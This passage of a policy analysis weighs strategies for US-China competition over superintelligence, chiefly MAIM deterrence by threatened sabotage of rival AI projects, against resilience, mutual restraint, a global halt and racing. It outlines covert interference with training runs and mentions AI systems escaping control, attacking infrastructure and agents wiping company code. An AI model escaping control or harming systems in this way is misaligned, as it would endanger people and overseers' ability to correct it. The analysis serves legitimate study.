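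These are good reasons to expect China to find out about the project, but they don't settle whether China could stop it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more defiant version in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed rules. The case against seeking a monopoly therefore depends on whether rivals can disable a project.

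### Up the escalation ladder

The mildest act on the ladder is espionage. Spies find out what a rival is building, how far it has got and where the important machines are. A state needs this information to choose a target, though gathering it doesn't stop the project. Stealing a finished model goes a little further, because it also reduces the lead that made the rival's project threatening.

Covert sabotage is the next rung. Insiders or hackers interfere with training so that the finished model performs worse than its makers hoped. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the developer may blame its own engineers. This makes the sabotage less likely to start a war, but it also means that the victim may not realise anyone is warning it. Hendrycks and Khoja want the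 lower rungs to communicate a rival's growing discomfort. Sabotage can't do that if the victim mistakes it for a bug, so a state that wants to send a message has to give up some deniability.

An overt cyberattack disrupts a data centre or its power supply, and the victim knows that somebody did it deliberately, which sharply raises the danger of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attack on one data centre might fall well short of that threshold, but it might not if it also cut off power to a city.

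Physical strikes on data centres are higher on the ladder. Hendrycks calls them "pretty needless", since a state could achieve the same result by disabling a nearby power plant with a cyberattack. They are included mainly as a warning of what could follow if milder acts fail.

The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. By this point the strategy has moved from denial to punishment. MIRI considers this much more dangerous, but suspects that a determined rival would not give way to anything less. Hendrycks and colleagues are rather vague about this rung. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds some detail. The actions it considers possible include assassinating researchers and, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure and the electrical grid.

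### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts their strategy. Their recommendations are meant to make sabotage less likely to end in war.

The simplest measure is to make the escalation ladder common knowledge. Suppose American engineers discover Chinese code in the cooling system of a data centre. If both governments have discussed what sabotage of an AI project would look like, Washington can read the intrusion as a protest against one project. If they haven't, it might look like preparation for an attack on Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to improve their cyber tools for disabling AI projects, so that a worried leader can try a cyberattack before a missile strike.

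Building data centres in remote places is meant to limit the harm if a state does attack one. Hendrycks borrows the idea from nuclear planners, who came to prefer aiming at military bases over cities. If a data centre is in the desert and has its own power plant, an attacker can disable it without cutting off a hospital's electricity. This would protect civilians, although it might not calm the government that owned the data centre. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended.

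Chip tracking helps keep the number of players small. Two governments with embassies and experienced diplomats can agree on what a cyberattack means, but an extremist group with a warehouse of smuggled chips is outside that agreement and may not care about the consequences.

Transparency is supposed to prevent mistakes about which projects are dangerous. A data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model, and a frightened rival might attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and suggest inspections for AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand such access. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs to see a rival's project before it can threaten to punish a particular violation, but under this plan it has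 to make the threat before it is allowed to see the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with their own spies and move to agreed verification later. That solves the problem if the spies are good enough, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the strategy's inventors admit.

The most controversial recommendation is that states should not harden their AI sites. If a country began to move its largest data centres into mountains, its rivals might conclude that it was about to bid for dominance, and might attack while they still could. Hendrycks also does not want AI companies to try to keep out a superpower's spies, because he thinks this would take many years, drive away foreign talent and leave rivals uncertain. Delaney says that in practice companies would stop short of "level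 5", the highest level on a security scale that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, devised for AI laboratories.

Deterrence by threatened sabotage would be hard for a government to accept. A spy who can observe a training run may also be able to copy the model, and anyone who finds a hole in a company's defences can use it. The policy works only if companies can build defences strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let in Chinese intelligence. As criminals gain access to AI systems that are good at hacking, the gap between those two levels will shrink.

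### How MAIM differs from MAD

Much of the early criticism compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including an obvious red line, a clear view of incoming missiles and a retaliatory force that would survive the first attack. They find that MAIM lacks most of these features or has them only in doubtful form. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison was a teaching aid and that the two systems work differently.

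| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals want to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When they respond | After the attack has begun | Before the project is complete |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's society | Disables the project |
| Whether they must identify an attacker | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
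| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify restraint |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. Under MAD, a president who sees a suspicious signal on a radar screen can wait, because enough missiles will survive to retaliate. Waiting is dangerous under MAIM, because a rival that completes its superintelligence may be able to prevent any response. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the Cold War did not lead to direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal way of keeping order. He and his colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

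Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the pressure to strike early is real but blame the race to superintelligence for it. They argue that a state that feared defeat would be tempted to strike early even without MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that their strategy created the problem. It is less convincing as a defence of all their recommendations, because leaving data centres exposed makes an early strike easier and more tempting. Clear communication may reduce that temptation, but the stability would then come from the communication.

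Their own comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme fits better than MAD does. In both cases, a state damages a dangerous project instead of waiting to retaliate against what it produces. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and China both have them, so a saboteur would have much more to fear.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a project can fail without its owner knowing who caused the failure, and that the prospect of failure can still deter. Wildeford and Delaney's worry about whom to punish if an autonomous swarm of AI systems attacks doesn't apply to MAIM, which concerns attacks on AI projects, whoever or whatever carries them out. But attribution still matters after an attack, because a victim that can't identify the saboteur doesn't know whose demands to meet and might retaliate against the wrong country.

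MAIM is easier to defend because it only has to last for some years, so it can tolerate more weaknesses than MAD. MAD has had to hold for more than half a century, and its assumptions about rational leaders and secure arsenals have come under strain during that time. Whether some years are enough for MAIM depends on how quickly states can develop ways to check on one another. If that took decades, MAIM would need to be closer to MAD in durability, a standard that its defenders reject.

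### Would a lead be decisive?

No sensible state would risk a war to avoid being second to superintelligence if being second were merely inconvenient. Wildeford and Delaney offer several reasons why the leader's advantage might be modest. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and progress had been fairly steady. China could probably steal the best American models. It could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to be able to strike back after a nuclear attack, whatever AI its rival had.

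According to an article on the legal website Lawfare, new weapons have usually spread quickly to any country able to build them, and digital technology is easier to copy than most hardware. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant design would have to be tested and manufactured before it changed the balance of power, and that could take years.

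Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If a recursion makes research ten times faster, and China begins its own six months after the United States, the Americans will by then have made five years' worth of ordinary progress. The six-month delay would therefore leave a much larger gap in what each side's systems can do. Theft might not close that gap, because a country with fewer chips can't run as many copies of a stolen model.

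The calculation shows how a gap could open, but it assumes that research becomes and stays ten times faster. Slow experiments and limited chips could prevent this. Turning better AI into military dominance would be harder still. Delaney thinks that even an ingenious attempt to disable a large nuclear arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for launch, a risk few leaders would accept. So the claim that superintelligence would bring total dominance remains unproven, and the nuclear evidence weighs against it.

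The argument for MAIM can hold even if no state could actually gain a decisive lead, because states act on what they fear. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The second route to disaster does not depend on a decisive lead. If an AI system escaped control and attacked infrastructure around the world, China would suffer even if the American company that built it had been only a week ahead.

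A drawback of this weaker version is that, if the fear of a decisive lead is exaggerated, spreading the idea of MAIM could lead governments to see an ordinary commercial advance as a threat to their survival. A sensible government would want to correct that mistaken fear before basing plans on it.

### Would governments see the danger?

MAIM also fails if a government does not notice in time that it is about to lose. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be confident enough to act. Leaders would have to believe, strongly enough to risk a war, that superintelligence was possible, that their rival was close to it, and that it would give the rival a decisive advantage.

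Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and military hackers prepare attacks on it, as part of their job. They add that many American security analysts know the arguments about superintelligence, and that it would be unwise to assume their Chinese counterparts don't. This is persuasive for the less aggressive steps, since a spy agency can watch a laboratory without a theory of superintelligence. But only a national leader would order an open attack on another nuclear power, and that leader would need to be convinced by the arguments about superintelligence.

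For now, the evidence on Chinese beliefs points the other way. Mazarr says that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which the spread and use of AI matter as much as having the best model. Delaney finds influential people in China more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. He also observes that tracking a rival's progress is easier than predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology. In September 2026 both governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which suggests that they now worry about accidents, but not that they believe one of them is about to lose everything.

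How well MAIM works also depends on the pace of progress. A rival might miss a decisive stage that lasted only days, but if the stage lasted many years, the rival might catch up and have no reason to attack. MAIM works best when a recursion takes months or a few years, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections fall in that range.

Delaney puts the chance that China would expect near-total loss of power from an American superintelligence at about 70 percent. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China's sabotage would set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Deterrence requires all three, and multiplying them gives a chance of about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and small changes in them make a large difference to the result. A 25 percent chance is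 far from the "default" condition that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but a government planning a crash programme to build superintelligence would be foolish to ignore it.

### Is the threat legitimate?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that appeared within days of the original paper. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that a rival that threatens its project is defending itself. They regard a bid for such dominance as close to an act of war, since it could free one state from the nuclear deterrence that protects the others.

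The reply has some force, but it doesn't show that the description is wrong. A threat to break something unless its owner stops using it is coercive even when there is a good reason for it. It matters more whether the coercion is justified, which depends on what the other state is doing. A state seeking world domination would not announce it, so a rival would have to guess its aims after seeing a company train a large model, perhaps for drug research and office software as well as for the army.

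Existing norms do not support sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments treat AI training as normal, lawful business and would regard missiles aimed at a data centre as an outrage. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and training a model isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to catch up with the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But norms changed after 1945 because the world had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. It may take a similarly visible disaster to persuade other countries that a training run threatens their existence.

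Loss of control over AI could harm countries that have no part in the race, so they have a reasonable claim to object to a reckless project. Among the measures they could take, espionage is already common, and a quiet cyberattack that delays one dangerous training run is much easier to justify than a strike that kills the people in the building. These points support limited measures against an unusually dangerous project, but not a general right to attack a rival's AI industry.

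American supporters of the strategy must also accept that if Washington may threaten a Chinese laboratory, Beijing may threaten OpenAI, and an American president would have to treat that threat as part of a stable system. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to call this giving in to blackmail. They also see a real loss for the United States, which would give up the chance to use a lead in AI to make the world more democratic.

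Whether the military risk is worth accepting depends on what one fears most. Delaney compares a standoff that escalates into nuclear war, one that leads to a negotiated slowdown, and a future in which China does nothing and the United States reaches superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks AI will be very hard to control without extra time may accept considerable military risk to get the slowdown, but someone who thinks the technical problem is manageable, and who dreads nuclear war or a future shared with the Chinese Communist Party, will not.

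### What the strategy takes from the institutional route

The plan includes deterrence, nonproliferation and a programme to keep American industry competitive. Nonproliferation depends on public institutions, as the example of biological weapons shows. Hendrycks does not think a superpower would sabotage a rival's model for being good at virology, since the superpowers have other weapons and have already agreed to ban biological ones. The danger comes from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage does not deter, so someone has to test the model and add safeguards before its release.

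Hendrycks and colleagues support mandatory government testing, which puts them closer to the advocates of institutions than to those who favor a hands-off approach. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that companies should have to test for malicious uses, which seemed to take about a week. That estimate looks optimistic now that the American executive order allows the government up to 30 days. He expected the conflict between safety and speed to grow once AI agents could act for their users, partly because companies would face lawsuits over what the agents did.

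Gladstone's plan would have required a licence to train a large model, but Hendrycks and colleagues want licences for the sale of advanced chips and prefer to control developers through legal liability. A company that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to make the model safer, and its insurer has a reason to check that it does. Liability also avoids giving officials the power to choose who may compete. It works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and a court can award compensation only after the harm has happened.

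The strategy also depends on domestic institutions in a way that its proponents discuss less. MAIM's threats are aimed at states, but in the United States private companies decide when to start a training run, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe that most frontier companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. One of them could cross a line that Beijing considers intolerable before anyone in Washington knows about it. A government can hold back in response to a foreign threat only if it knows what its country's laboratories are doing and has the power to stop them. An agency that tests only the models companies choose to submit lacks both that knowledge and that power.

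## Restraint, resilience and other alternatives

People who expect little from voluntary tests and dislike leaving data centres open to foreign hackers have other strategies to choose from. Supporters of these alternatives each reject an assumption behind one or both of the main routes. The deterrence route assumes that a lead in AI could be sudden and decisive, or at least that states will fear so. The institutional route assumes that a government can keep frontier AI safe while companies go on building it. Both routes also assume that extra time is a benefit, which at least one political scientist disputes.

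### Promises in place of threats

Mazarr expects AI to advance in small, uneven steps, so he thinks the danger that MAIM's preventive attacks are meant to stop, a single advance that lets one country dominate the other, will probably never arise. He expects a series of separate emergencies instead. A terrorist group might make a pathogen with help from AI, or a system might escape control and damage infrastructure, and bombing Chinese data centres would do little about either. He also doubts that such bombing is feasible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

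Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and work together on dangers that both fear, such as biological terrorism. The United States would also limit how it used its new AI capabilities, to give China less reason to expect subjugation. It would spend heavily on intelligence to learn which Chinese capabilities were advancing fastest and who was behind any attack. It would also keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to panic.

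Resilience is the most important part of the plan. The United States would hide, disperse and harden its AI sites, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through cyberattacks and other disruption. Mazarr wants a potential attacker to conclude that the country would survive and hit back, as each superpower concluded about the other in the Cold War.

A promise not to attack is easily broken, and Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to suffice. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds a further problem by modeling two states that agree to hold back from AGI but can't directly see whether the other complies. Such an agreement lasts because each side expects cheating to be punished later. As AGI approaches, less time remains for punishment, so the threat deters less. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but not cheating by a state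 that simply wants to reach AGI first.

Mazarr is asking for something easier, because neither country would have to stop building AI, and a missile strike on a data centre is hard to hide. Reassurance also has a small precedent. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) treats that agreement as a modest foundation for further talks. A promise not to interfere covertly with training runs would be much harder to check, so there the plan has to rely on resilience. A company that can detect and undo sabotage depends less on China keeping its promise.

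Some parts of the plan also work against others. If both countries hide and disperse their AI sites, each will know less about the other's work and may fear that the other is seeking dominance. This matters less if Mazarr is right that no single project can decide the contest. If he is wrong, the plan relies on American investment and resilience to limit the harm. Those might be enough against a lead of a few months, but would protect much less against a runaway lead.

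### Absorbing a rival's breakthrough

Frelinger and Mueller want a strategy that would work whether AI advances quickly or slowly. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the competition to shooting rapids without a map, where the crew's first job is to keep the boat upright. They think governments have only limited influence over how fast the technology moves, so they disagree with anyone who expects to control the pace through licensing or sabotage.

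Frelinger and Mueller take the name of their strategy, AGI Rideout, from nuclear planning. A country that could ride out an attack did not have to respond at once. The superpowers reached that position between the 1950s and the late 1960s, as their arsenals became harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make a similar change by building an AI industry that is hard to cripple and developing counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

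Suppose American spies report that a Chinese laboratory has a system that can break into almost any network. If the power grid runs on old software and the best American models run in three data centres, the president may feel there are only days to act. If operators can run the grid by hand and the models run in thirty places, the president can wait for a second report, which may show the first was wrong. China also has less to gain from striking first. Neither government has to trust the other for this to work, which is an advantage over Mazarr's promises.

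But a rival might use an AI breakthrough to gain an economic advantage instead of to attack. According to RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader turn a head start into lasting economic dominance. Dispersing data centres does not protect a country from a rival whose economic lead grows every year.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives the best available reply. He argues that the first country to build advanced AI will receive the benefits over many years, and that the damage from accidents, which he thinks will be common, will also arrive over many years. His view of accidents draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack between them. Companies are now putting AI agents into systems like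 these. Agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information, and in a 2026 survey of firms that use AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

On this view, the total benefit minus the damage is what matters. For example, country A might get advanced AI today and gain 10 units a year from it, but lose 6 to accidents and misuse. Country B might get the same technology three years later and also gain 10 units a year, but lose only 3. A would net 4 a year and B would net 7, so B's total would overtake A's seven years after A got the technology.

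The result depends on A's gains staying at 10. If A uses its early lead to build still better AI, and its gains grow each year, B may never catch up. Jackson claims only that resilience could let a latecomer win in the many possible futures between radical abundance and catastrophe. That is reasonable, and most of the measures he has in mind would be worth paying for even without a race. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) goes further and proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy, instead of waiting to see what happens.

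Resilience offers less protection where attack is easier than defence, as may be true of pathogens, and no society can recover from an accident that kills everyone.

### Stopping everyone

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, say extinction is likely if companies build superintelligence soon. The leading companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and many experts expect them to succeed within a few years. Nobody has a reliable way to understand or steer such systems. If one surpassed humanity at everything of strategic importance and pursued goals that conflicted with human interests, people would probably lose. Barnett and Scher therefore reject the idea that companies can keep building more capable models as long as someone tests each one.

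Under the proposal, governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor frontier AI and stop it everywhere. They would later use it to impose a halt until researchers had good reason to be confident that they could resume safely, which might take decades. A government could want the Off Switch without accepting the extinction argument, because the same powers would help it act against terrorists or in an emergency.

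Barnett and Scher compare the risks of this proposal with those of three other ways the world might respond. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. A Light-Touch world is much like the present one, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In a Threat of Sabotage world, which resembles MAIM, states keep AI progress slow by interfering with one another's projects or threatening to.

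| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in of values or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Threat of Sabotage does fairly well here. It slows AI development and requires little cooperation, and Barnett and Scher are interested in whether it could lead to an agreed Off Switch. They rank it below a halt because an act of sabotage could start a war, and because the standoff is stable only while states can see and damage one another's projects. Doing so is probably easy now, when training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change, and a state that could no longer see its rival's projects might fear the worst.

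The ratings are the authors' judgements, and the most questionable is the low rating for risk of war under a halt. It makes sense if all the major powers have agreed to stop. If one refused, the others would have to let it continue or force it to stop, and forcing a nuclear power to stop would carry much the same danger as MAIM. The four scenarios also barely account for a strict domestic regime like the one Calder faced, which would be tougher than Light-Touch but leave companies free to build a model that passed.

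Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, states the usual objection to a moratorium in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A moratorium deals with the danger of a rogue AI, but it might let China or another country race ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. He also objects that a Manhattan Project for AGI could provoke China into racing. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt, however, would bind every country, and governments would build the means to enforce it beforehand. This answers the worry about a one-sided pause, provided that countries can check on one another, but it leaves open how to persuade China to join. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI, perhaps for decades, and a government that doubted the extinction argument would see that as a serious loss.

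### Why winning may not pay

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to persuade people with much more hawkish assumptions. They grant at first that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, but they still conclude that racing is a mistake, even for the country that would probably win.

Their main reason is that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and making AI obey its owners prevents only some of them. An obedient system could still help a small group seize power. A rival that expected to lose could still start a war. People might also voluntarily hand over one decision after another to machines until they had little control left. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and new institutions, which a country can't speed up the way it can speed up research.

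Racing also weakens testing. A dangerous-capability evaluation is useful only if someone can act on a bad result, and a developer that has to stay ahead can't stop without losing its lead. If a race doubles the pace of development, safety researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models and use it in their work before a more dangerous one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate its rivals. An intelligence recursion might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and no country would have the advantage if control were lost.

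Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum frame the argument as a prisoner's dilemma. As supporters of racing see it, each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer scores 4 and its rival 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the added risks, and the lone racer's score to 3 because its lead may not be decisive. A state that is certain its rival will hold back then gains nothing by racing.

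A state is never certain that its rival will hold back. With these scores, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so even a slight doubt favours racing. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, but that ranking is enough to produce this result. Something has to lower the score for racing alone. If sanctions took one more point from the lone racer, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more likely to hold back than to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that cooperation becomes possible once his model includes catastrophic risks that build up over time.

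The threat of sabotage could impose such a penalty, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would work only for a time. Chips keep improving, and researchers keep finding algorithms that need less computing for the same result. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years, even without better chips. Advances in distributed training could also let a developer split the work among many sites. Eventually a developer could surpass today's most advanced AI without a large data centre, and a saboteur would have no obvious target.

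The standoff could become more dangerous before then. AI systems may become good at finding and fixing flaws in their owners' defences, which would make cyberattacks and covert sabotage harder. If large data centres were still necessary, missiles might be the only threat left, and a false report about one building could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether this standoff is more or less likely than a race to lead to nuclear war. They would consider deterrence mainly as an emergency measure to gain time, and they prefer enforceable agreements on safe development.

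Better chips and algorithms would weaken a halt too, because governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett and Scher's open questions include which chips a halt would have to cover and what governments could control besides chips and security.

These arguments may not reassure a government that expects China to race whatever it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it is certain of that, but they deny that it could be certain. They argue that an American race would give China a reason to start one, and that the United States can use sanctions or offers of cooperation to influence China's choice. They also argued in 2025 that there was no AGI race yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. This evidence is weaker than their point about provocation,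 because it is more than a year old and a single decision in Beijing could change the situation.

### Would faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a volume with colleagues, argues that a long wait for AGI is dangerous, while almost everyone else in the debate wants more time. She is most worried about the period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close a rival is or what it intends.

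Kreps's argument builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe. When a state can't tell whether a new capability is defensive, it assumes the worst and arms in response, and in a crisis it may strike before its position gets worse. Kreps thinks AI makes this problem unusually bad. States can count missiles by satellite, but much AI progress is in private code and data. If states moved through this period quickly and could see roughly how far their rivals had got, they would have less time to misjudge one another.

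She also expects AGI to help once it arrives. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use it to model how the other side would respond and where the crisis might lead. Countries would run their own systems but test them on shared assumptions. Even rivals might then make similar forecasts of what a dangerous move would cause, and diplomats could use those forecasts in their work.

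Much of this argument depends on openness more than on speed. Kreps assumes that governments and companies can see one another's test results and the scale of their training runs, but that would reduce suspicion in a slow race as well. Her historical example also counts against the argument. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but the atomic bomb already existed by 1945, so its arrival did not end the uncertainty. By Frelinger and Mueller's account, stability came later, when both sides had forces that could survive an attack.

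Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite side in the same volume. He says competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed a model's release for many months. He expects the same pressure to affect armed forces. Two automated defence systems could react rapidly to each other, as trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, and start a war before anyone understood what was happening.

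The two also disagree about timing. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, so hurrying through it would save little time and sacrifice a lot of safety.

Brundage wants common safety standards, ways to check compliance, and incentives to take part. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, he thinks the United States and China might both benefit if each had strong security around its most advanced AI, just as each generally wants the other to keep its nuclear weapons secure. Agreed standards may fail, and he acknowledges that the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons. He is more hopeful about AI because developers need large numbers of specialised chips,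 which are easier to track than biological laboratories.

Kreps could answer that slow development would not produce the careful world Brundage wants, and might instead produce many secret, half-finished systems with unpredictable faults and no shared standards. That is a real danger, but so far rapid progress has not made governments more open. The American framework for testing frontier models, for example, is still secret.

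### Keeping the choice open

A government might put off choosing among these uncertain strategies. In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen examines seven kinds of strategy, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each depends on unsettled assumptions. Committing too early could rule out better options, and so could waiting too long. He wants the United States to build up its advantages while keeping its ability to choose.

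However, preparing for one strategy can interfere with another. A government can't both leave its data centres exposed for MAIM and disperse them for Rideout. China may also not see much difference between building up an advantage and seeking dominance.

Some preparations are useful under almost any strategy, which makes Chessen's position easier to defend. RAND recommends that states treat licences, inspections, incident reports and registers of computing power as part of their security, because a government that doesn't know what its own AI industry is doing can't prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement. The same measures would help it enforce a halt, or find out that one of its companies was about to provoke a foreign attack.

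## Would threatened sabotage deter a state from racing?

The threat of a foreign attack is useful only if it changes what a government does, and Rehman and colleagues doubt that it would. A state that gives in stops its project, while a state that ignores the threat may lose its project but has some chance of finishing first. If the two losses are about the same size, the state may as well keep going.

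David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, reaches a similar conclusion using seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, two concern the threat's credibility, and two concern the state's decision. The last two require that the threatened harm outweigh the expected gain and that leaders respond to incentives. Abecassis thinks MAIM is weak on the first of these, because a government that hopes for world dominance or fears being dominated may see the delay he expects from sabotage as a minor setback.

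### How likely does sabotage have to be?

A small model with invented numbers shows how much a threat has to achieve. Suppose that a state that holds back gains nothing and loses nothing. If it races, it pays a cost *c* whatever happens. Its rivals disable the project with probability *s*. If they fail, the state wins a prize *V*. If they succeed, it gets no prize and also suffers any further punishment *K*, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets. Racing is worthwhile on average if

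(1 − *s*)*V* − *sK* − *c* > 0.

The state therefore races whenever *s* is below (*V* − *c*)/(*V* + *K*). If the prize is worth 100, racing costs 10 and there is no further punishment, the threat deters only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. At 80 percent, racing is still worth 10 on average. A further punishment of 20 lowers the threshold to 75 percent.

The bigger the prize, the more likely sabotage must be to deter a state from racing. If *V* is 1,000, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 97 percent even with a punishment of 20. This is awkward for MAIM, because the belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes a rival more willing to attack but also makes the racing state harder to deter.

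In the model so far, sabotage ends the project. To put numbers on Abecassis's objection, suppose instead that sabotage only delays the project, and the state still has a 30 percent chance of the prize. Without further punishment, racing is then worthwhile even if sabotage is certain, since the state spends 10 for a chance worth 30. With a punishment of 20, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain.

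Heavier punishment would help deter racing, but the amount needed is large. If the chance of a serious setback is 60 percent, as Delaney estimates, *K* would have to be more than 50, or half the value of the prize, to make racing a bad bet, even if the setback ended the project. Punishment on that scale would probably require actions at the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

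Leaders may not go by averages, however. At an 80 percent chance of sabotage, four attempts in five cost 10 and bring nothing, and a cautious government might refuse the gamble even though the average return is positive. Abecassis counts this in MAIM's favour, but he points out that the same uncertainty could make leaders reckless if they assume the worst about a rival. In the United States, private companies do most of the spending, and a government might let them carry on for fear that stepping in would lose the race, without anyone in office having decided that racing was worth the risk.

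### What does holding back cost?

Under MAIM, a state would have to give up a bid for dominance, and above all an intelligence recursion. It could still run its data centres, sell AI services and use AI in its armed forces, all of which an attack on those data centres could interrupt. The state would therefore lose much less through restraint than through sabotage. Rehman and colleagues miss this difference in their objection because they treat restraint as the loss of the whole programme.

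If holding back is worth 30 in the model instead of 0, the chance of sabotage needed to deter a state from racing falls from 75 to 50 percent.

How much of AI's benefits a state keeps by complying depends on where the red line is. Abecassis points out that AI improves broadly, so a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. If staying behind the line means giving up the best programming models, states lose a lot by holding back. He would still draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders could monitor it more easily. An earlier line would probably make sabotage more likely to succeed, but countries would lose more by complying, since they would have to wait for many ordinary benefits of AI.

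Suppose a state would lose 20 on average by holding back, because its rival may race and win. With a punishment of 20, the probability of successful sabotage needed to deter the state then rises from 75 to about 92 percent. With no punishment, even sabotage that is certain to succeed would not deter it, because it would lose only 10 from a failed attempt.

These figures assume that a state avoids the loss of 20 if it races and fails, perhaps because the attempt leaves it with enough chips and researchers to stay close to its rival. If it suffers both that loss and a punishment of 20, the bar is about 79 percent. The effect is smaller, but the threat still works less well than it would against a state that trusted its rival to hold back.

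| Prize | Further punishment | Value of holding back | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
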